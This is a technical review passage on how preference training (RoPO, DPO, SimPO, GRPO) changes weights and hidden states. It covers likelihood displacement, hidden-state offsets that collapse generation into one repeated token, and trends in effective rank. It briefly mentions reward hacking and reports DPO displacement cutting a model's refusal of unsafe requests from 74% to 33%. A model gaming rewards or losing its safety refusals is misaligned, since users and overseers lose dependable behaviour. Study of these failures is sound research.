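In the best-controlled test, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a variant with the same number of parameters as RoPO, but multiplied the weight matrix by the orthogonal matrix on the other side. This mixes the units' weight vectors and changes the angles between them. Across three benchmarks and two models, the variant's length-weighted win rate was on average 2.5 points lower than RoPO's. The difference was 4.7 points on MT-Bench with Mistral-7B but only 0.1 with Llama-3-8B.

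This result suggests that fixed angles help alignment, at least in some settings. However, the variant's answers were only 1% to 9% longer than RoPO's. With Mistral-7B on MT-Bench, the average length was 968 for RoPO, 1,059 for the variant and 1,591 for full DPO. The variant therefore avoided most of the growth in length seen with full DPO, even though its angles could change. The researchers did not report forgetting or diversity for this variant, so its effect on those symptoms is unknown.

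Keeping the angles between weight vectors fixed is not enough for good alignment. When Yang and colleagues removed the reflections from RoPO, its MT-Bench score with Llama-3-8B dropped from 28.3 to 16.8, even though the remaining rotations preserved every angle. DoRA, a version of LoRA that trains lengths and directions separately without fixing the angles, scored higher, at 20.7. With Mistral-7B, DoRA scored lower, at 17.0 compared with 19.6 for RoPO without reflections. These differences probably depend partly on how flexible each method is.

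Long answers also have non-geometric explanations. In 2024, Yang and colleagues suggested that DPO suppresses the marker that ends a response, because rejected responses contain it too. SamPO and LD-DPO shortened DPO's answers by changing only the loss. RoPO may work partly like a stronger KL penalty. During training, it suppressed the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses less than DPO did, and raising DPO's $\beta$ to 0.3 had a similar effect. A stronger penalty does not explain all of RoPO's effects, since DPO with $\beta = 0.3$ still produced much longer answers than RoPO on Mistral-7B and scored only 13.8 on MT-Bench.

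Neither paper measured the effective rank of the hidden states, which Li and colleagues found to rise during DPO. The experiments also involved no verifier and no training against a learned reward model, so they do not cover the other kinds of reward hacking described earlier. Yang and colleagues (2024) used a learned reward model only to score finished answers.

### Why singular values can stay the same while angles change

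Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, found that fine-tuning hardly changes the singular values of a model's weight matrices. They compared released models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters before and after 29 training stages, including SFT, DPO and several forms of reinforcement learning. The claim that DPO makes weight vectors cluster comes from a study that measured a different property, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

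Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into components. Each component maps one direction of the incoming hidden state to one direction of the layer's output, with a strength given by its singular value. Qi and colleagues expressed each update in terms of the pretrained model's components and divided it into three parts. "Reshaping" changes the strengths of the components, "rotation" connects input directions to different output directions, and "routing" uses directions outside the original set.

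The table shows the three DPO steps that were analysed separately. The change in the weights is the size of the update relative to the size of the weights before the update. The change in singular values is the largest change in any singular value of a matrix, as a percentage of that matrix's largest singular value, averaged over matrices.

| Base model | Change in weights | Change in singular values | Stable rank before DPO | Stable rank after DPO |
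|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.03% | 0.01% | 176.3 | 176.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.2% | 0.02% | 140.6 | 140.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.7% | 0.03% | 181.2 | 181.2 |

The stable ranks here were computed from weight matrices, so they do not show whether the hidden states kept their rank. SFT changed the weights by 0.6% to 29%, more than DPO did, and changed their stable rank by up to about 3% in either direction.

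Two matrices can have the same singular values even when the angles between their weight vectors differ. The clustered weight vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) form a matrix with singular values of about 1.41 and 0.14, and so do the perpendicular vectors (1.41, 0) and (0, 0.14). Stable rank, effective rank and every other measure calculated from the singular values are therefore the same for both pairs, but the clustered pair has about seven times the energy of the perpendicular pair.

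The two pairs differ in the lengths of their vectors, but pairs with the same singular values can differ in angle even when all the vectors have the same length. For example, two vectors of length 1 at 60 degrees to each other have the same singular values as two at 120 degrees, because reversing one vector turns either pair into the other. The energy is 2 at 60 degrees and 1.15 at 120 degrees. As noted earlier, reversing a weight vector barely changes what its unit computes, so the higher energy at 60 degrees does not mean more redundancy.

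The angles between a layer's weight vectors generally depend on the layer's singular values and output directions. Changing only the input directions does not affect the angles. RoPO changes the input directions and the lengths of the weight vectors. The 2024 variant that allowed the angles to change altered the output directions instead. Apart from the effect of the trained lengths, this variant also kept the singular values fixed, so it is an example of training that changes the angles but not the singular values.

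For this reason, *HOFT* is wrong to treat equal singular values as guaranteeing equal energy. Moreno Arcas and colleagues rotate both the input and the output directions, which generally changes the angles. Their method still did about as well as LoRA on the eight commonsense tasks after ordinary supervised training, averaging 87.4% against 87.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and 88.9% against 89.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. Its success is therefore not evidence for keeping the angles fixed.

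The findings on energy and singular values can both be correct, but the updates are so small that they limit how much the weight vectors could plausibly cluster. The Mistral-7B step in the table produced the chat model Zephyr from the same base model that Yang and colleagues used. A weight vector that moves by 0.7% of its length changes direction by at most 0.4 degrees, so two perpendicular vectors that each move this far would still be at least 89.2 degrees apart. The 0.7% covers all the analysed matrices together, so some units may have moved further, and the training runs in the RoPO papers may have changed the weights more. Still, an ordinary DPO run does not appear to pull most weight vectors close together.

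The stability of the singular values is also not very surprising, because almost any small update would leave them nearly unchanged, whether or not it did harm. To a first approximation, a small update changes the singular values only through its reshaping part. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, that part has 4,096 of the 16.8 million entries, so it would contain only about 0.02% of the squared size of an update in a random direction.

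Qi and colleagues also tested which parts of an update matter by removing reshaping and measuring accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. For 24 of the 25 training steps that had improved accuracy by at least one point, accuracy without reshaping stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's. The exception was a small model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points and often kept reconsidering its reasoning without reaching an answer. The test is not very informative for DPO, because reshaping made up so little of the update. In most of the training steps, removing a random part of the same size also made little difference. The Zephyr step was not among the 25 because DPO had lowered the model's mathematics score from 5.7% to 3.1%.

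*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that a model forgets less if training keeps its pretrained singular directions in place. In the first attention layer of three models, the strongest 5% of singular directions accounted for about 20% of a gradient-based measure of how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. If the paper is right, large rotations would make RoPO forget a lot, because it allows the input directions to move freely. RoPO's good retention may therefore depend on rotating the weights only slightly.

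Testing whether DPO changes the angles between weight vectors requires separating changes in the output directions from changes in the input directions. Qi and colleagues measured a rotation part that combines both, and they suggest separating them in future work. Researchers could also compare the hyperspherical energy of Zephyr with that of the SFT model it came from, since both models are publicly available.

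## Hidden states during preference optimisation

Small weight changes in every layer can add up to a large change in the final hidden state, which determines the next token. Research links that state to two failures of preference training, neither of which requires a fall in effective rank. One line of work uses the similarity of hidden states to predict which preference pairs will make the chosen response less likely. Another traces a breakdown in text generation to a single vector that training adds to nearly every hidden state.

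### Likelihood displacement

When likelihood displacement makes a chosen response less probable, the lost probability must go to other responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues call displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They found both kinds even when they trained on a single prompt. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

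An example shows how "Yes" can gain probability. Suppose the model's stored vectors for the three tokens differ only along one axis, where "Yes" lies at 2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden state in the direction from "Never" to "No", which is also the direction of "Yes". Moving it by 1 changes the tokens' logits (the inner products that determine their probabilities) by 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". Probabilities of 5%, 85% and 10% would become about 75%, 24% and 1%. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" now has most of the probability.

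In longer responses, the similarity of hidden states matters too, because every position uses the same stored token vectors. Making a token less likely after one hidden state tends to make it less likely after similar ones. Training against a rejected response can therefore also lower a chosen response with similar hidden states. Razin and colleagues derived a score for this effect, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

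$$\text{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

Here $H_c$ is the sum of the final hidden states over the chosen response, and $H_r$ is the same sum over the rejected one. The derivation treats hidden states as free parameters and replaces a set of coefficients, which were mostly positive in practice, with 1.

To test the score, they ranked preference pairs by it, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the order of the groups by score exactly matched their order by severity of displacement for all three models tested. Chosen responses became more likely after training on the lowest-scoring groups and much less likely after training on the highest-scoring ones. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits between the responses and the inner product of their last hidden states, did not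 predict displacement.

CHES also depends on response length. If all hidden states were the same vector of length 1, a pair with 100 chosen tokens and 150 rejected ones would score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000. With the token counts swapped, the score would be −7,500. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the relevant inner products were positive, so response length may explain part of what the score predicts.

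Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate rose when they trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Adding an SFT term, which rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely, also prevented the fall but raised the refusal rate less.

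### Why both probabilities move together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain displacement through gradients instead of hidden states. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the directions in which the weights would have to move to raise the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fastest. One small DPO step changes those log-probabilities by approximately

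$$C\big(\lVert g_c\rVert^2-g_c\cdot g_r\big) \quad\text{and}\quad C\big(g_c\cdot g_r-\lVert g_r\rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is positive. If the squared lengths are 4 and 9 and the inner product is 5, the chosen response falls by $C$ and the rejected one by $4C$. The gap grows by $3C$, so the loss improves. Yuan and colleagues often found the rejected gradient to be longer than the chosen one, as in this example.

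One experiment tested the role of shared words by training GPT-2 small to classify the sentiment of short messages. When the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct one became more likely. When both continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the correct response became less likely, and longer endings led to a larger fall. The gradients for the shared words were similar across the two responses, while those for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions.

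Other researchers also attribute displacement to pairs whose chosen and rejected responses are similar, although *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that they measure similarity in different ways. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points to interactions between training examples. In its experiment, one training step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, but also made other responses with similar meanings more likely. This effect could cause displacement in a large dataset, but it cannot be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues found displacement when training on a single prompt.

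Several changes to the loss reduce displacement. According to *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026), many preference losses push the model in the same directions and differ only in how much weight they give each one. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that adding an SFT term, which gives the chosen response more weight, largely suppressed displacement in a length-normalised version of DPO. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) argues that DPO leaves absolute probabilities undetermined because it oversimplifies a regularising term, and restores the full term. But less displacement need not mean better answers. SquaredPO, a variant from *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), consistently showed less displacement than DPO, but on MT-Bench it was slightly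 better than DPO at coding, worse at science and technology questions, and about equal otherwise.

### The same effect with verifiable rewards

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The researchers sampled eight answers to each mathematics question and took one training step. For some questions, the correct answers barely gained probability or lost it. The wrong answers to these questions were often nearly right, so penalising every token in them also penalised correct steps.

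One study extended the hidden-state analysis to groups of answers and used it to predict which questions would be worst affected. In one model, the ten questions it predicted included half of the actual ten worst, compared with 17.5% for a random ranking. In another, the figures were 60% and 21%. Reducing the penalty on wrong-answer tokens whose hidden states most resembled those in correct answers raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1% to 41.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 33.9% to 36.3% for Qwen2.5-3B. Removing all penalties on wrong answers lowered the first model's accuracy to 39.8%, so the penalties are also useful.

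*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) applies the analysis to models that use search tools. It identifies a second cause besides similar hidden states: wrong answers to which the model assigns low probability can produce disproportionately large updates.

### A shared shift that ends in one repeated token

Displacement lowers the probability of a response without necessarily harming the text that the model writes. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, studied how preference training can go further and destroy generation. Their main loss scores each response by its average log-probability per token. For a pair with scores $s_c$ and $s_r$, the loss is

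$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_c-s_r)\big)$$

For a longer ranked list, the ranking loss in preference ranking optimisation (PRO) compares the best response with all the others, then the second-best with those below it, and so on. PRO also trains directly on the best response. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes PRO as scaling each comparison by the difference in reward.

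Yun Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. After three passes over the data, the model put the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 96% of the texts it generated were degenerate, mostly endless repetitions of "textt", a very rare token. That token had received 89% of the probability that training took from other tokens.

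The researchers repeated the experiment with 17 base-model lineages of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed within six times the base budget, six of them within the base budget. Twelve of the 14 settled on a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Llama-3.2-3B did not collapse within six times the budget, and Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B did not collapse within three times the budget, the most tried on them. Most runs used LoRA, but Llama-2-7B also collapsed with full fine-tuning.

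To find the cause, the researchers compared the final hidden states of the trained and base models on the same text. At each position $t$ they split the change into two parts:

$$h_t-h_t^{\text{base}}=b+r_t$$

The common-mode offset $b$ is the average change over all positions in a set of rejected responses, and $r_t$ is the remaining change at position $t$. The offset was very similar across prompts, and the offsets for chosen and rejected responses had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.996.

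### Why a ranking loss barely penalises the offset

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term, $\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$, where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. If an offset raises one rare token's logit enough, the normalising term grows at every position, and the tokens in both responses lose probability. For example, the average log-probability might fall from −1 to −16 for the chosen response and from −2 to −17 for the rejected one. Both responses are now almost impossible under the model, but the gap between their averages is still 1, so the loss is unchanged.

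In practice, an offset to the hidden states affects the chosen and rejected responses slightly differently. When the offset is small, the change in loss depends only on the offset's component along one direction, roughly the one that raises the chosen score relative to the rejected score. Llama-2-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so there are 4,095 perpendicular directions in which a small offset has almost no effect on the loss.

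Yun Li and colleagues measured this by adding the trained offsets to the base models' hidden states. In four collapsing runs, the offset lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats in an average list. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a token that leads another by one nat is about 2.7 times as probable.) The cosine between the offset and the direction that separates the two scores was at most 0.16. *MetaSteer* (2026) also describes DPO as adding an approximately fixed direction to the final hidden state, but its direction separates a preferred token from a rejected one. The offset in the four collapsing runs was almost perpendicular to that kind of direction.

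The lack of resistance explains why an offset can keep growing, but not why it appears. An offset can appear without a ranking loss. Llama-2-7B trained only to imitate the best responses developed an offset of length 56, compared with 92 in the collapsed model. That offset raised no token's logit by more than 3.4 and caused no collapse. The ranking loss seems to determine the offset's direction and how large it grows.

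### Four interventions on the offset

Adding the offset $b$ alone to the base model's hidden states made the repeated token the most probable one at nearly every position in the rejected responses, more often than in the fully trained model. Adding $r_t$ alone rarely made it the most probable.

Next, they subtracted the offset from the hidden states before scoring the rejected responses during training, so an offset pointing at a rare token no longer lowered those scores. On the driving data, Llama-2-7B still developed a long offset, but it no longer pointed at a single token and the model did not collapse.

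Injecting the trained offset into an untouched base model made the repeated token dominate on every held-out prompt, while random vectors of the same length caused no collapse. When the researchers removed the part of the offset that pointed at this token before injecting the rest, the model collapsed onto a different token.

Subtracting half of the offset from the collapsed model while it generated text reduced the share of degenerate texts from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. Subtracting all of it reduced the share to 7%. Blocking only the repeated token left 22% of texts degenerate, because a rare Cyrillic token replaced it. The repaired model wrote normal text but did not use the required answer format, which it had never learned.

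These tests are good evidence that the offset causes the repetition. Three of them act just before the output layer, where adding a vector to the hidden state adds a fixed bonus to each token's logit. They show which part of the final hidden state causes the repetition, but not how training produced the offset. Only the remaining test, which hid the offset, changed the training.

### The threshold for a takeover

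The offset has to overcome the base model's preference for other tokens. Yun Li and colleagues define the base gap at a position as the lead, in nats, of the base model's top token over the token that might replace it. The gain is how far the offset raises the possible replacement relative to the top token, and the dose is the gain divided by the base gap.

If the base gap is 20 nats and the gain is 25, the dose is 25/20, or 1.25. The rare token is then 5 nats ahead, which makes it about 150 times as probable as the token the base model preferred. At half the strength, the gain is 12.5 and the dose is 0.625. The rare token is still 7.5 nats behind, which makes it about 1,800 times less probable. A growing offset can therefore have little visible effect for a long time and then quickly make the rare token the more probable one. In most of the lineages tracked during training, the token that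 eventually dominated went from leading at under 10% of rejected positions to leading at a majority of them within 100 steps.

Across 510 training snapshots, no token led at a majority of rejected positions while its median dose was below one. This is partly arithmetic, since a dose above one means that the offset alone would put the token on top. But it also shows that the remaining part, $r_t$, did not cause a takeover by itself in these runs. A median dose above one was not always enough to cause a takeover. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fragment "e" reached a median dose of 2.75 but led at only 29% of positions, and the generated text stayed nearly as fluent as the base model's.

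Some rare tokens are vulnerable because their stored vectors are unusually long, so the same offset raises their logits more. But on UltraFeedback, Llama-2-7B collapsed onto "Conf", an ordinary token. This collapse also differs from an effect Ren and Sutherland described, in which training against rejected responses pushes probability towards tokens the base model already favours. In the driving runs, the tokens that took over typically started 17 to 39 nats behind.

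### How far each loss keeps pushing

Preference losses differ in how far they keep widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses. The gradient of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is proportional in size to $\sigma(-m)$, which falls from 0.5 at $m=0$ to 0.0067 at $m=5$. It never reaches zero, but Yun Li and colleagues treat $m=5$, where it is about 1% of its initial size, as the stopping point. They call the gap per token at that point the loss's demand.

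For the per-token ranking loss, $m=\beta(s_c-s_r)$. With $\beta=0.12$, $m$ reaches 5 when the gap $s_c-s_r$ is 5/0.12, or about 42 nats per token. SimPO also averages log-probabilities over tokens but subtracts a target margin $\gamma$, so the required gap is $(5+\gamma)/\beta$. With $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=2.5$, this is 2.4 nats per token. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response. With $\beta=0.1$ and an average response of 182 tokens, its required gap is 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token.

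The table shows runs on the same UltraFeedback pairs. All start from the base model Llama-2-7B unless marked otherwise. The last column is the share of prompts on which a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

| Training | Budget | Demand (nats) | Offset length | Dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
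| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 84 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 79 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO with LoRA | 1× | 2.4 | 114 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 1× | 2.4 | 65 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 3× | 2.4 | 85 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-3.1-8B | 3× | 2.4 | 101 | 1.30 | 86% | 3% |
| SimPO from an SFT model, Llama-3-8B | 1× | 3.0 | 33 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
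| SimPO from an SFT model, Llama-3-8B | 3× | 3.0 | 77 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 14 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 44 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Yun Li and colleagues attribute the absence of collapse under DPO to the small gap it requires within each preference pair. Once most pairs have a gap of 0.3 nats per token, the gradient is small, so the offset in the hidden states stays short and spread over many tokens. DPO's reference model does not explain the result, since hidden states collapsed under the per-token loss even with a reference model.

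However, a low demand does not limit the offset itself. It limits the gap between two scores, which the offset hardly affects. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly, or correctly but by a small margin, also keep producing updates. With full-parameter SimPO, tripling the budget gave the offset time to grow and concentrate on a few tokens, until its dose exceeded one on both Llama-2 and Llama-3.1.

The researchers' experiments suggest that demand is only part of the explanation. They reduced DPO's $\beta$ to as low as 0.0003, which raises its demand to about 92 nats, but no run with summed log-probabilities reached a dose of one. Conversely, per-token ranking with $\beta=10$ has a demand of only 0.5 nats, yet the model's text still deteriorated into strings of unrelated words.

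SimPO's text deteriorated in the same way at the base budget, which is why its win rate is so low despite few degenerate samples. Counts of repeated phrases do not detect this failure. Adding SimPO's offset to the base model did not reproduce the deterioration either, so the offset does not account for all the damage.

Developers usually start from an SFT model, and doing so prevented collapse for at least three times the budget. When the researchers added an offset from a collapsed Llama-3.1 model to the SFT model, the dose was still 1.12, compared with 1.27 for the corresponding base model. They conclude that SFT probably only delays collapse, but no run that started from an SFT model collapsed.

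### Penalising the offset

Yun Li and colleagues hid the offset and added two penalties, one that grows with the offset's length and one that grows with the largest increase the offset gives to any token's logit. They also kept an SFT term on the chosen response. With one or both penalties, four models avoided collapse at budgets that had otherwise caused it, up to three times the base budget. At most 20% of the displaced probability went to any one token, and the models still ranked 94% to 96% of unseen pairs correctly. With the SFT term alone, 71% of the displaced probability in Llama-2-7B still went to one token.

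At six times the budget, the penalties were less reliable. On OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, the position-specific part $r_t$ began to raise the dominant token instead. Penalising $r_t$ as well solved the problem on OLMo-3, but OLMo-2 then began to cycle through related words.

On UltraFeedback, the penalties did not clearly improve the answers. The full method won 65% of comparisons with the base model, but the SFT term alone won 64%. Without the SFT term, hiding the offset and applying the second penalty gave a win rate of only 17%. RoPO, which fixes the angles between weight vectors, does not directly limit the offset, because the final hidden states can still shift together.

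### Ranking accuracy and early warning

Scores on standard checks during preference training can improve while the model's text gets worse. Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, runs with higher ranking accuracy on unseen pairs tended to have lower win rates under Skywork-Reward-V2 (correlation −0.78). The correlation was −0.79 under a second reward model.

Most of this correlation comes from differences between types of training. The five runs that used DPO or a full-strength SFT term had accuracies of 63% to 64% and win rates of 64% to 68%. The other eleven, mostly SimPO and per-token ranking, had accuracies of 67% to 76% and win rates of 6% to 26%. Within those eleven, the rounded figures give a correlation of only about −0.3. The SimPO runs that started from an SFT model give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in training length and schedule. As training length tripled,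 accuracy rose from 67% to 75% and the win rate fell from 63% to 34%. Both judges are reward models, and the researchers did not collect human ratings.

The offset may give an earlier warning. In seven of the nine lineages that the researchers examined every 50 steps, the token that the model ended up repeating was among the eight that the offset raised most before it took over, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. However, they found this signal in completed runs, where they already knew which token to look for. A healthy model's offset also has eight most-raised tokens, so a usable alarm would need a threshold and a measured false-alarm rate. The dose is a more specific signal, and its median passed one before the takeover in all nine lineages.

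The gap between chosen and rejected scores would not work as a warning sign, because one token began to dominate at a gap of 13–27 nats on OLMo-3 but 44–59 nats on OLMo-2. It is also unclear how often ordinary training would need such a warning. The experiments mostly started from base models, used two datasets, and repeated only the main settings with additional random seeds.

### Why effective rank can miss this failure

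Adding the same vector to every hidden state doesn't change the centred effective rank, because centring removes that vector. A model shifted this way could therefore repeat one token endlessly and still have exactly the same centred effective rank as before, if researchers measured both versions on the same fixed text.

In real training, the position-specific part $r_t$ can raise or lower the effective rank, and Yun Li and colleagues did not report how it changed. The rank measured on the collapsed model's own output would probably be low, but only after the repetition had become visible.

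Average cosine similarity and uncentred rank measures respond to a shared shift, but they do not measure whether the shift favours a particular token. SimPO with LoRA produced a longer offset than the collapsed per-token run (114 against 84), yet its dose was only 0.29. To find out whether an offset favours a token, a researcher has to pass it through the output layer and check which logits it raises.

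## Effective rank across post-training stages

Two research groups tracked the effective rank of hidden states across training stages and found opposite trends during SFT. Li and colleagues measured a rise during SFT and DPO and a fall during RLVR. Liu and colleagues measured a fall at each of four successive SFT stages. Both groups centre the hidden states and use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, so the formula does not explain the conflict. Weight spectra do not explain it either, since Qi and colleagues found they hardly change in post-training.

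### A rise during SFT and DPO, then a fall during RLVR

Li and colleagues first measured RankMe during pretraining in two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia. It fell quickly while the learning rate was still ramping up, and the models wrote repetitive text during this phase. It then grew two- to threefold before declining again. During the growth, the Pythia models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data more closely. Most of their improvement on trivia questions came during the later decline, so a falling rank coincided with repetitive text early in pretraining and with better answers later.

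The post-training experiments used Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter assistant that the research institute AI2 built from Llama-3.1-8B by applying SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. At each checkpoint, RankMe was computed from the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each web-text extract. It rose steadily through SFT and DPO, then fell steadily through RLVR.

This result comes from one model and one order of stages, so it does not separate the effect of RLVR from the effects of earlier stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) studies models' values instead of their geometry, but it addresses this problem by comparing five training paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses the Olmo 3 models, some of which AI2 trained with reinforcement learning directly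 from the base model. Measuring effective rank in the models trained this way would show whether reinforcement learning lowers it even without earlier SFT and DPO.

The rise during DPO may also have little to do with learning preferences. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compared a DPO run with a control that used the same data but swapped the chosen and rejected responses in half of the pairs, which left no net preference to learn. The two weight updates had almost the same normalised stable rank (0.053 and 0.055, against 0.436 for random noise). The experiment measured weight updates, but the same control would help with hidden states. If RankMe rose equally with swapped pairs, the cause would be the text or the amount of training rather than the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

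### What RLVR gained and lost

Li and colleagues tested Tülu before and during RLVR on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems. They estimated pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, from 512 attempts per problem. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model had a higher pass@16 than the DPO model it started from, but a lower pass@256 than both the DPO model and an intermediate RLVR checkpoint.

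Both can happen in a set of just two problems. Suppose the DPO model solves each problem on 2% of its attempts, which gives it a 28% chance of solving a given problem within 16 attempts and a 99% chance within 256. If RLVR raises the success rate to 50% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, the model almost always solves the first within 16 attempts and never solves the second. Pass@16 therefore rises from 28% to 50%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

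The drop in pass@256 is a loss of diversity, which is different from both overfitting and reward hacking. At 16 attempts, the lower-rank model solved more problems. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions, but describe their findings as "primarily correlational". Rank and pass@256 fell during the same run, but any other quantity that declined steadily with training would show the same correlation.

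A model's outputs can also get worse while its hidden states keep the relevant information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed an Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%, but the accuracy of a probe (a small classifier trained on the hidden states) showed no detectable trend. In OLMo-2-7B, probe accuracy rose from 79% to 95% between the base model and SFT, then levelled off through DPO and RLVR. If Tülu resembles OLMo-2-7B, this kind of information stayed readable in its hidden states while its effective rank rose and then fell.

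### Evidence of worse performance on other data

Li and colleagues conclude that SFT and DPO make a model fit its training data better but perform less well on different data. Their evidence for the weaker performance on different data comes from SFT on a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, and they did not run the corresponding test for DPO.

In one experiment, OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining were each fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Checkpoints with more pretraining had lower loss on held-out conversations from the same dataset. On AlpacaFarm, a different chat dataset, the paper's main text reports that loss increased with more pretraining, while its appendix reports that loss levelled off or got slightly worse.

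They also fine-tuned a second copy of each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm, and a language model judged the two copies' answers to AlpacaEval prompts, which suit the AlpacaFarm copy. With five random seeds, the Anthropic-HH copy's win rate dropped from 14% to 9% as pretraining went on, so the choice of fine-tuning data mattered more for later checkpoints. The AlpacaFarm copies may have improved, so the drop does not show that the Anthropic-HH copies got worse. Anthropic-HH copies from late in pretraining won almost half of their direct comparisons with the copy of the final checkpoint, so they were about equally good.

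The experiment also did not vary the rise in RankMe that SFT causes, which is the rise the claim is about. Li and colleagues instead compared base models whose RankMe had risen with longer pretraining, which changes much else besides rank. Even the association with rank depends on which checkpoints one includes. Across OLMo-2-1B's pretraining as a whole, higher accuracy on science questions went with lower RankMe (correlation −0.62), and the five Pythia models showed the same pattern (−0.64 to −0.89).

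### Which directions the answers depend on

Li and colleagues' ablation, introduced earlier, shows why a fall in effective rank is hard to interpret. The six pretrained models answered science questions about as well without their highest-variance directions, but with only the top 10, their accuracy was 16% to 23%, no better than guessing among the four options.

The fall in RankMe during RLVR would therefore matter more if the low-variance directions shrank than if the leading ones grew. The ablation does not show which happened, because Li and colleagues ran it on pretrained models, not on Tülu before and after RLVR. It is also far more drastic than a change in rank during fine-tuning, since it keeps 10 directions and removes all the others.

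### Four SFT stages in a row

Liu and colleagues instead studied whether a long chain of fine-tuning stages makes the next task harder to learn. In their most detailed example, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA on general instructions, mathematics, code and safety refusals, in that order. After each stage, they measured the model's hidden states on a fixed set of texts. They then gave each checkpoint the same small amount of training on a new task and scored the result. Effective rank here is a fraction of the number of dimensions, and logit entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its next-token probabilities.

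| Checkpoint | Score on trained task | Effective rank | Anisotropy | Logit entropy | Score on future task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 54.2 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.34 | 71.0 |
| General SFT | 62.8 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 4.12 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics SFT | 67.5 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 3.88 | 66.8 |
| Code SFT | 66.9 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 3.74 | 64.9 |
| Safety SFT | 70.1 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 3.21 | 60.7 |
| Refresh | – | 0.64 | 0.14 | 3.67 | 65.2 |

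Across the first five checkpoints, effective rank has a correlation of 0.99 with the future-task score. The number of completed stages correlates just as strongly with the score (−0.99), as do anisotropy (within 0.004 of −1) and logit entropy (within 0.004 of 1). Because each of these quantities moves steadily in one direction, five checkpoints are not enough to show which one matters.

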